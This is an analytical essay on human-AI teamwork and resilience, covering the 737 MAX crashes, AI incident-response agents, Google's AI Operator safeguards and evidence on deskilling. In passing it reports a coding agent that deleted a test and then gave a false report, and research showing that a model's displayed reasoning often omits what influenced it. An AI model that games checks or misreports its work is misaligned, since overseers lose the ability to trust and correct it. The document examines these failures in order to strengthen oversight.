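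Designers often divide a job into tasks and assign each to a person or a machine. Johnson and colleagues concentrate on how the person and the machine depend on each other. A dependency is *hard* when one party cannot do the task without the other, and *soft* when one party could manage alone but would do better with help, such as a warning or a note that someone is running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mostly in how they handle soft dependencies.

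Help can also create new dependencies. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

The method begins with a table of the steps in a job and what each one requires. For every step, the designers judge how reliably each team member could do it alone and how much the others could help. They choose which kinds of help to support, and from this they work out who has to see, predict or redirect what. Whenever they add a feature, they check whether it has got in the way of help elsewhere. For an AI agent that repairs an online shop during an outage, part of the table might be:

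| Step | Can the agent do it alone? | What an engineer could add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the logs for a cause | Yes | News of a change that is not in the logs | A way to add facts during the search |
| Choose which service to shut off | Not reliably | Knowledge of which customers would suffer most | A pause that shows the options |
| Undo the latest release | Yes | A check for urgent repairs in it | A list of what the agent is about to remove |

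A designer who asked only what the agent could do alone would fully automate the first and third steps and lose the engineer's help with both.

Johnson's team used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA. Each team had a human operator guide a simulated humanoid robot as it crossed mud and debris, got into and out of a car, and attached a hose to a spigot. DARPA limited communication with the robot to encourage autonomy. Johnson's team accepted a penalty for communicating more and won with 52 points to the runner-up's 39.

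The team had first tried to automate picking up the hose with a recorded sequence of movements. This often failed, because the robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Playing the sequence one step at a time let the operator spot a mistake, but they still had to abandon the attempt and start again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used about 50 such sequences across five hose runs. Half ran without intervention, and the team recovered from all eight that failed.

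Rarely used controls also mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% moved individual joints, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. An engineer looking at usage figures might have removed the joint controls.

One win by the method's inventors does not show that the method caused it, since the team may have had better programmers. The account of the hose is more persuasive because the same people tried three designs on the same task. It is also a good example of graceful extensibility, because the operator adapted when the script no longer covered the situation.

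### The 737 MAX

In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about literal-minded machines, which cannot detect when their model of the world is wrong and so can take actions that fit the model but not the actual situation. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes a related problem that Woods calls "strong silent automation", which acts with great authority but does not give people the signals they need to work with it. Boeing's 737 MAX showed how dangerous such automation can be when it is also wrong.

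The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within three seconds. It did not expect them to encounter MCAS in normal flight, so it proposed leaving the system out of their manual, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed.

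During development, Boeing raised the limit on each activation from 0.6 degrees of tail movement to 2.5, out of a possible 4.2, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move the tail all the way.

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, the plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. After 12 activations, the crew stopped this by flipping two switches that cut off the electric motor for the tail. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail with a hand-operated wheel. In his report, the captain did not mention the switches or the stall warning that had been active throughout the flight.

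So the crew who flew the same aircraft the next morning, as flight 610, did not know what the previous crew had learned. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times in about five minutes while the first officer searched through checklists. The captain then handed over the controls without saying how much correction the aircraft needed. In the last minute, MCAS pushed the nose down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer countered it with the electric trim for about 10. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

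Common ground had broken down between Boeing and the pilots, between one crew and the next, and finally between the two pilots in the cockpit. Better teamwork in the cockpit might have saved the flight, but nobody had told the pilots about the system they were trying to understand together.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. According to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, a sensor had failed after hitting something, most likely a bird. Ethiopia's investigators blamed Boeing for giving pilots too little information about MCAS, the system that pushed the plane's nose down. The NTSB called this misleading because Boeing had sent information to every airline with the aircraft four months before the crash. The pilots did use the cutout switches. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers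 No Analysis* explains that this interrupted MCAS but left them only the hand-operated wheel. The aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept the wheel from turning. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* describes a cockpit recording in which both pilots strain to move the wheel and say it isn't working. When the crew turned the electric motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

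The second crash shows why observability and directability are both necessary. These pilots had worked out which switches to use but still could not regain control of the aircraft.

After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, acts only once on a false reading and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training. The software changes make MCAS less likely to act on bad sensor data and easier for pilots to overpower, but do little to improve how it communicates with them. This is closer to Leveson's approach than to Klein's.

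Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish a machine's *self-sufficiency*, how well it can manage alone, from its *self-directedness*, how freely people let it act. People over-trust a machine when they give it more freedom than its ability justifies, as with MCAS, and under-rely on it when they give it too little. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have been so costly.

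Poor coordination only partly explains the crashes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, also blames Boeing's management for a lack of transparency and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight.

Unlike MCAS, which was literal-minded, today's AI agents can check whether their picture of the world is right. But they can still get it wrong, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook real systems for simulated ones. Fresh copies of the model did better, which suggests that it could notice such a mismatch but lost some of that ability over a long run.

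### Common ground during an outage

Common ground is hard to maintain during an outage because the facts keep changing and nobody knows the whole system. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, argued in a February 2026 post, *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, that the new AI tools for outages address only part of the work. Products from PagerDuty, Datadog, Microsoft and others are meant to find and repair the fault. As far as Hochstein could tell, none of them was designed to coordinate the people responding.

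Suppose a database is overloaded. The team that owns it can see that the pattern of requests has changed, but only the team whose software sends the requests can explain why. An incident manager brings these teams together, tells newcomers what is happening, and keeps track of who is pursuing which theory. Hochstein expects that responding to outages will always take several agents or people, partly because a single investigator can get stuck on one idea.

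An AI tool can already summarize the situation for an engineer who has just joined. But someone has to ask for the summary, and it soon goes out of date. If the responders learn something important every three minutes, an engineer who read the summary 15 minutes ago has missed five developments. A coordinator would have to notice that the engineer was working from old information and interrupt them, which requires some idea of what each responder believes. In Klein's terms, Hochstein wants tools that can model their teammates and manage attention.

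Keeping everyone informed gets harder as a team adds agents. Four engineers form six pairs. Adding six AI agents raises that to 45, including 24 pairs that join a person to an agent and 15 that join two agents. A commenter on Hochstein's post described how an AI agent could change something without telling anyone, another part of the system could change it back, and the two could keep undoing each other's work. A coordinator who deals separately with each of the other nine team members reduces the 45 connections to nine, but can then become overloaded.

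A company called Vibranium Labs replied to the post that it was building this kind of coordinator, but its announcement is not evidence that the tool works. A customer could test the tool in a practice outage by stopping everyone at random moments and asking each person what the leading theory is and who is working on it. The tool is helping if people's answers agree more often when they use it than when they don't, and they repair the fault at least as quickly.

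### Do people and AI do better together?

Experiments have mostly tested whether a person with AI outperforms either of them alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 such experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. It tended to do worse on decisions and did better at creating content. Working together helped when the person alone was better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better.

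Adding a person can make the results worse than the AI's alone. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%, and the person overrules the AI in one case out of ten. If the person chooses those cases at random, the pair is right 89% of the time. If the person instead overrules the AI in cases where it is right only half the time, and is still right in 80% of them, the pair is right 93% of the time. To improve the results, the person needs to recognize when the AI is likely to be wrong, which depends on observability.

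These experiments ended in 2023 and mostly gave people advice to accept or reject, so they provide little evidence about agents that work alongside people for hours. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a 2025 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, came closer to ordinary work. It randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 and pairs with AI 0.39. Adding a human partner therefore raised the average score very little for people who already had AI.

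This may not be a good reason for a manager to break up teams, because the participants had a well-defined task and nothing went wrong partway through. A second person may be worth much more when the AI misunderstands the situation or the task suddenly changes. To find out, researchers would have to introduce a surprise halfway through, such as a new safety rule that makes the best ideas unusable, and compare how well each group recovers.

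### Is displayed reasoning enough?

Many agents now display their reasoning as they work, which sometimes meets the demand for observability. Anyone who read the reasoning of the coding agent that deleted a test would have caught the deletion, despite the agent's false report.

But the text may leave out what influenced the agent. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers planted hints in test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is old now, but Anthropic was too trusting in its first explanation of the 2026 break-ins, which suggests that a model's own account can still mislead.

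Reasoning that doesn't match an agent's behavior can be worse than none, because a reader will think they share common ground with the agent when they don't. However, Christoffersen and Woods were concerned with whether people can see what a machine is doing and what it will do next, not with a true account of its inner workings. According to the House committee's report, Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. Such a light could have shown the Lion Air pilots what was moving the tail, even though it would have explained nothing about the system's calculations.

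A company could test this by showing one group of engineers an agent's actions and another group the actions and the reasoning, then asking both to predict the agent's next step. The reasoning makes the agent more observable if the second group predicts better, including when the agent is about to do something harmful. A log that the agent cannot edit is better evidence of its past actions than its own account.

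### Can software keep a commitment?

The Basic Compact is a commitment, and there is a good case that software cannot make one. A colleague who promises to watch the database overnight has a reputation to lose and may feel bad about falling asleep, but an agent can produce the same promise without a reputation at stake or any guilt about failing. Bradshaw and colleagues favor designing machines for teamwork, but they insist that only people are held responsible for the consequences and decide how much authority a machine gets. Calling an agent a teammate could encourage its users to trust it as they would a person, and to assume it will speak up when something is wrong.

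Klein and colleagues would accept much of this. They wrote that no machine existing or foreseeable at the time could enter fully into such an agreement, and they hoped only for restricted versions. Their challenges also apply without the metaphor of an agreement. A designer can check whether an agent reports that it is stuck, stops when told to and warns people before it reaches its limits, all without knowing whether the agent means what it says. People already coordinate with partners that cannot enter into an agreement, such as guide dogs.

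The reply is useful for designing agents but not for deciding who is responsible for their work. A guide dog's owner can predict much of its behavior on an unfamiliar street from its training, while an AI agent's good record may not carry over to a new task or a new version of the model. So when an agent promises to watch the database overnight, the company should treat the promise as a description of what the agent will probably do. It still needs an engineer on call who has agreed to respond if the agent doesn't.

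## Does reliance on AI erode people's ability to handle surprises?

An engineer who has agreed to step in when an AI agent fails may not have repaired a database by hand for a year. Psychologists worried about this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the tasks left to people more difficult, and that people may matter more as the automation improves.

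### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and want to replace them, so they automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions.

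Taking over is harder still, because something has usually gone wrong by then and the operator needs more skill than on a normal day. Operators used to get that skill from routine work, which the machine now does. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Engineers can quickly lose practice when AI takes over routine work. Suppose ten engineers share 200 incidents a year, 20 of them hard, so each engineer handles 18 routine incidents and 2 hard ones. If an AI agent takes over the routine incidents, each engineer handles only the 2 hard ones. A newcomer would then need 50 years to see 100 incidents, instead of 5. The company could shrink the team to four, which would raise each engineer's share to 5 incidents a year but leave fewer people to respond to a large outage.

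### Four losses

Bainbridge's paper describes four things that people or their employers can lose:

- *Manual skill* is the ability to carry out an action smoothly. An experienced plant operator can change the output of a process with a few adjustments. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own control is causing the swings.
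- *Diagnostic skill* is the ability to work out what is wrong and devise a response. It depends on knowing how the system behaves. People learn this by running the system and seeing the results, and they recall it less easily when they seldom use it.
- *Knowledge of the current state* is a picture of what the system is doing now and will probably do next. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it.
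- *The supply of new experts* depends on beginners getting practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Reliance on AI can erode different parts of people's ability to handle surprises at very different speeds. In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people who had relied on an expert system for navigation decisions understood the situation less well and decided more slowly after the system failed. Their skills had no time to fade, so they had probably stopped following events. A good handover can fix this in minutes. A shortage of new experts can take decades to appear, and a company will not notice it by testing its current staff.

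In software, manual skill matters least, because typing a command is easy. Diagnosis is the hard part of most outages.

### Airline pilots

Aviation has the longest experience with skilled people supervising reliable machines. In *Flying the needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. Long-haul pilots fly fewer approaches of any kind, so the study is better evidence about lack of practice than about automation.

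Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practiced them. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

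The two studies can both be right about manual skill, since a pilot can become less precise and still fly well enough. Casner's result is more relevant to AI because it concerns diagnosis and knowledge of the current state, but it is statistically weaker, with only 16 pilots.

### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that began using an AI tool in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Afterwards the tool was on for some days and off for others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The 19 doctors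 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the share of patients in whom they found an adenoma in these examinations fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The study counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

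| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The less experienced doctors appeared to improve from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the improvement disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients.

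The Polish result has several possible explanations besides AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, partly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have caused the drop. The drop was largest at the centers that had started with the highest rates, which may partly reflect chance, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors also found fewer adenomas on days with AI than they had before it arrived, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload would explain a fall on days both with and without AI, but the same pattern would appear if doctors had become less attentive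 and AI only partly made up for it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Polish doctors had probably formed a habit of waiting for the AI's marks rather than lost the skill of finding adenomas. This is only partly reassuring for an organization worried about surprises. If its AI fails at noon, it needs people who can work without it that afternoon, and an average over the following months could hide a bad first week.

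A Japanese study also found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a center where half the rooms had AI. Detection without AI held steady, and doctors who were already good at it improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that it covers a single center and that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Even so, the Norwegian and Japanese results make a lasting loss of skill unlikely for this task, at least over a few years, though they do not rule out a temporary loss of attention.

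### Programmers who learn with AI

The experts in these studies already had the skill that AI might erode. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire a new skill when they can use AI. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once, and had them write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI chat assistant for anything, including the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

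The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. It finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The largest gap was on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, so they probably learned more about what goes wrong.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, roughly as well as the group without AI. The four who let it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to find or check for errors averaged 24% and were the slowest. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, cautions that the quiz came right after the task and may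 not predict long-term skill. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to damage skills more than a chat assistant does, because the user doesn't have to think of a question.

Other evidence on learners is mixed. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practiced with a code generator did as well as others once it was taken away, and slightly but not significantly better a week later. They had to modify code by hand during training, which may have kept them thinking. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers for up to eight years. Stronger signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement, except among those on the rosters of two elite competitions that ban AI. The competitions may select people who use AI to learn more rather than to practice less.

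*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments repeatedly find that people's unaided ability stays the same or declines after they use AI, but that nobody has shown this happening at scale. Companies record what their staff produce with AI, which reveals little about what the staff learn.

Reports from working programmers suggest how such a loss could happen. Engineers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said that with AI they break problems down less and use the debugger less. Both activities give practice in diagnosis. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with junior developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI had already answered, though they still asked about business rules and architecture. This saves the seniors time, but a senior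 who never hears the basic questions may not find out what a junior doesn't understand.

### Do these studies test surprises?

Most of these studies tested routine work, but resilience engineers are concerned with events nobody planned for. The Polish doctors searched for the same growths as before, and the programmers answered questions about a library they had just used.

People improvise with skills they already have, so a decline in routine skill is fairly good evidence that they will handle surprises less well. The staff who opened the shower rooms at Mackay Memorial had to know how to treat a burn. An engineer who can no longer trace ordinary faults will probably also struggle with unfamiliar ones.

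Steady performance on routine work is much weaker evidence that people can still handle surprises. In 2013, Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that their regular training already covered. The pilots responded well and in much the same way when an emergency came in the usual training format, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. The Norwegian and Japanese doctors could therefore have kept their ordinary detection rates and still become worse at handling something unusual, but nobody tested whether they had.

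Automation can also help people in an emergency. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots reported more planning during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because it left them free to think. They reported less planning with the autopilot on in abnormal weather or other outside conditions, probably because the autopilot dealt with those itself.

A company could directly test the school's claim that AI erodes people's ability to handle surprises. For six months, half of its on-call engineers, chosen at random, would diagnose some incidents themselves while the other half left them all to AI. Both halves would then face the same unfamiliar failure in a copy of the system, with the AI switched off. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but rests on indirect evidence. That evidence is strongest for worse diagnosis and poorer knowledge of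 the system's current state, and weak for a lasting loss of routine skill among experts.

### Google's case for letting skills go

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google accept that engineers will lose some skills, and write that "attempting to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". As AI takes over routine repairs, they want site reliability engineers to become architects of AI safety, who set limits on agents, curate the data for testing them and govern what they do.

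There is a good case for giving up some skills to AI. People have long given up skills when a machine became reliable enough, and they have often used the time well. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" and compare AI to calculators and autopilots. A doctor who doesn't have to scan every frame for polyps might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth.

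If the AI is nearly always available, the loss of skill may also hardly matter. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' facilities, in which AI raised detection for doctors of all skill levels. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 30% to 40%, reliance on it lowers the unaided rate to 24%, and the AI is unavailable on 1% of days. The doctor then finds growths in 39.84% of patients, compared with 39.9% if the unaided rate had stayed at 30%. Hardly any hospital would give up the AI to recover that difference.

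Even Bainbridge agrees with part of Google's argument. She wrote that when a failure develops within seconds, people cannot respond in time, so the response has to be automatic. She added that if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

Loss of skill does much more harm when AI fails on the most difficult days. In the colonoscopy example, the AI breaks on an ordinary day, with the usual mix of patients. In an online service, however, engineers may get only the outages that AI could not repair. Suppose these are 1% of outages but account for half of all downtime. If engineers who are out of practice take twice as long to fix them, total downtime rises by half.

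### Can people design safeguards without operating experience?

Google's design still depends on people who know how to repair things. When its agent, AI Operator, cannot find the cause of a failure, it hands the case to an engineer with a record of its investigation. The record is a sensible way to update the engineer on the current state of the system, but the engineer also needs enough diagnostic skill to see where the agent's investigation went wrong.

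Testing the agents takes similar skill. Google compares their actions with "Golden Data", which are expert-verified records of the right response to past incidents. Engineers supply much of this data by accepting, changing or rejecting the system's suggestions about how an incident was fixed. An engineer who has never repaired the service could easily accept a plausible mistake, and Google would then be testing its agents against a wrong answer. As agents handle more incidents, there will also be fewer human repairs to learn from.

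People can design some safeguards with little operating experience. An engineer who has never been on call can work out that an agent must not shut down more servers than the service can spare. Incompatible medical connectors prevent a fatal mix-up even if their designer has never worked on a ward.

Other safeguards depend on what people will do under pressure, and designers without operating experience tend to guess wrong. The designers of barcode systems expected labels to be readable. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a false activation of MCAS within a few seconds. It kept that assumption even though one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, according to the House committee's report on the 737 MAX. Operating experience therefore helps only if designers have to take it into account.

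Google's results so far cannot settle the question because its current architects used to be operators, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's automated plants. The real test requires engineers who have never done the old job. Google could get an early answer by asking two groups to write limits for the same agent. One group would have two years of on-call experience, and the other would have spent the same time studying system design. Google could then replay 50 past incidents and count the harmful actions each set of limits allows and the useful repairs it blocks. If the groups did equally well, Google would be right to let the old skills lapse, at least among the people who write safeguards.

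### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they had to provide simulators. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule real or simulated work with the AI switched off, and to track doctors' performance with AI separately from their performance without it. They report no trial of either idea.

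The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that switching off the AI is enough. Of the 1,382 examinations in the study after AI arrived, the doctors did 648 (47%) without it. If AI did cause the decline, this unaided practice did not prevent it, even though it was far more than most hospitals would schedule.

The doctors may have lacked feedback. Bainbridge thought that people learn how a process behaves by acting and finding out whether they were right, but a doctor who overlooks an adenoma on a day without AI usually never learns of it. A hospital could have the doctor search first and then show what the AI would have marked. Similarly, an engineer could write down a diagnosis before opening the agent's. The lost time would matter in a serious outage but not much in a minor one.

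Practicing without AI on real patients can also harm them. Taking the Norwegian percentages at face value, switching off the AI for 100 patients of the less experienced doctors would cause those doctors to miss polyps in about 8 of them. AI made no significant difference for the experienced doctors in that study, so practicing without it would probably do their patients little harm.

Simulators avoid this harm, but as Bainbridge recognized, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, and she found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. An experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018) supports her view. Twenty pilots practiced handling control problems in a simulator, ten in a predictable way and ten with varied problems they didn't know were coming. The second group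 took longer to identify the failures during practice but understood and handled a later surprise better. The study was small and tested the pilots soon after training, but it was right to measure whether practice carries over to an unexpected event.

Software teams can do this with few resources. Google's engineers have long played a game called Wheel of Misfortune, in which one engineer acts out a past outage and another has to diagnose it. To prepare for AI failures, the person running the game could take away the AI agent halfway through, or have it keep giving the wrong diagnosis.

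People also have to actually practice without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilot studies, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers got reliable compliance only after they moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. The paid participants had little to gain from learning, but an employee with a deadline has a similar reason to cheat. A company that wants its engineers to stay in practice will probably have to set aside time for exercises and block AI during them.

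## Can AI agents supply the adaptive capacity themselves?

Companies would have less reason to keep engineers in practice if AI agents could handle surprises themselves. Software outages are a good test of whether agents can, because companies already use them to respond to outages and engineers can usually work out afterwards what went wrong.

### The case that they can

Resilience engineers concluded that an organization loses adaptive capacity when it takes people out of the work, but this may not hold for today's AI agents. Most of the field's evidence about automation comes from machines that followed fixed rules, such as the computers in Bainbridge's process plants and MCAS on the 737 MAX. Those machines could not try anything their designers had not programmed, whereas today's agents form hypotheses, look for evidence and try something else when a repair fails.

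*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie's March 2026 talk at the QCon London conference, gives an example from his job keeping Anthropic's Claude models running. On New Year's Eve one of the models began returning errors, and he asked Claude to investigate. It found a bug in the image-processing code, then noticed that about 200 accounts were triggering the bug by sending exactly 22 images each. It looked for similar accounts and found roughly 4,000, most of which had never sent a request. Claude told him to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie had given Claude notes on how the system works, but on his own he would have reported the bug and missed the fraud.

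Agents also seem to do better with fewer instructions. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared simple setups that leave the reasoning to the model with published agents whose designers had scripted part of the investigation. On 90 recorded failures, using three mid-tier models, the simple setups named a true cause first in 65–77% of cases and the scripted agents in 16–53%. One scripted agent saw the logs only if its procedure included a step for them. Hollnagel makes the same complaint about procedures for people. However, the study excluded failures with several simultaneous faults, which are common in the outages that worry resilience engineers most.

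### Google's AI Operator

Google gives its agents more freedom in stages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the AI does | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Nothing beyond ordinary monitoring | Investigate and repair |
| L1, assisted | Investigates and suggests a cause | Choose the repair and carry it out |
| L2, partial | Proposes a repair and carries it out once approved | Approve each repair |
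| L3, high | Repairs specific, well-defined problems without approval | Handle novel situations |
| L4, full | Tries one repair after another until the service is stable, even where no simple playbook applies | Nothing, unless they choose to step in |

Google's agent for outages, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents. It has not reached L4, the level that includes most of what resilience engineers mean by adaptive capacity.

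When an alert fires, AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents. Engineers can read its reasoning and redirect it at each step. AI Operator then chooses a repair, waits for a set time and checks whether the alert has cleared. If not, it investigates again and tries something else, which is a modest form of adaptation.

AI Operator can carry out repairs only through a safety gateway called Actus, which offers a fixed list of tools, such as one that moves traffic away from a group of servers. Actus does a dry run of the requested action, confirms that it addresses an open incident and checks for other actions under way. If the risk looks high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and requires an engineer's approval. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action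 in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

The automatic return to human approval is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the decision to engineers when conditions are most unusual. Google still relies on people to handle surprises, even though it expects them to lose some of their repair skills.

Google reports that two tools that assist people reduced the average time it takes to mitigate an incident, meaning to stop the harm. One suggests a likely cause to the engineer on call, and it cut the time by 10% in an A/B test. The other, a set of dashboards that gather the relevant evidence, cut it by roughly 44%, but only for "supported incidents". The dashboards run more than a hundred checks written by product teams, so most supported incidents are probably of kinds that somebody had anticipated. If supported incidents made up a quarter of all incidents and would otherwise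 take as long as the rest, a 44% cut would lower the overall average by 11%.

AI Operator itself has run on thousands of incidents, but Google does not report how often its repairs worked.

### Misreading the evidence

Palcuie said Claude cannot fix incidents on its own. He called it superhuman at gathering evidence but dangerous at working out what the evidence means. In his example, the servers that run Claude cache the results of processing a prompt so that they don't have to repeat the work. When the cache fails, they have to process many prompts again, and his graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Every time he asked Claude about such a graph, it concluded that demand had grown and recommended adding servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He can write a note about this mistake, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in situations that no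 note covers.

Palcuie works for the company that makes Claude, which makes his skepticism somewhat more credible. But he spoke in March, and developers have released several stronger models since.

In *Dear researchers*, a June 2026 appeal for more research on outages, Hochstein calls AI tools for diagnosis "hit-and-miss". He is more concerned that engineers can't easily tell from the output how far to trust it, so the AI's diagnosis becomes one more uncertain signal to weigh.

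A wrong diagnosis sometimes does little harm. Hochstein explains that responders try to restore service before they fully understand the fault, so they often undo recent changes on weak evidence. An agent can help by quickly listing the changes that might be responsible. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an evening when about 44 software tests had stopped running, and Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. If a team can easily reverse a change, it can try three of an agent's suggestions even if two of them turn out to be wrong.

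An agent's mistakes do more harm when it keeps acting on them. *Fixation* is the tendency to keep pursuing one hypothesis after it has stopped being productive. In *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, Hochstein argues that no single agent will ever be immune to it, just as intelligent people aren't. Responders have to recover from every outage, so even an agent that rarely gets stuck will sometimes need a colleague with a different idea.

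*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) found that anchoring on an early idea and stalled reasoning both strongly predicted wrong diagnoses. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), three agents that kept returning to the data as evidence emerged were right in 78–80% of cases. An agent that fixed its hypotheses at the start was right in 48%, and one that answered as soon as it could was right in 47%. The agents differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that better design can greatly reduce fixation. Hochstein's "never" is therefore hard to justify, although his advice to involve a second responder doesn't depend on it.

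### How engineers repaired Bluesky

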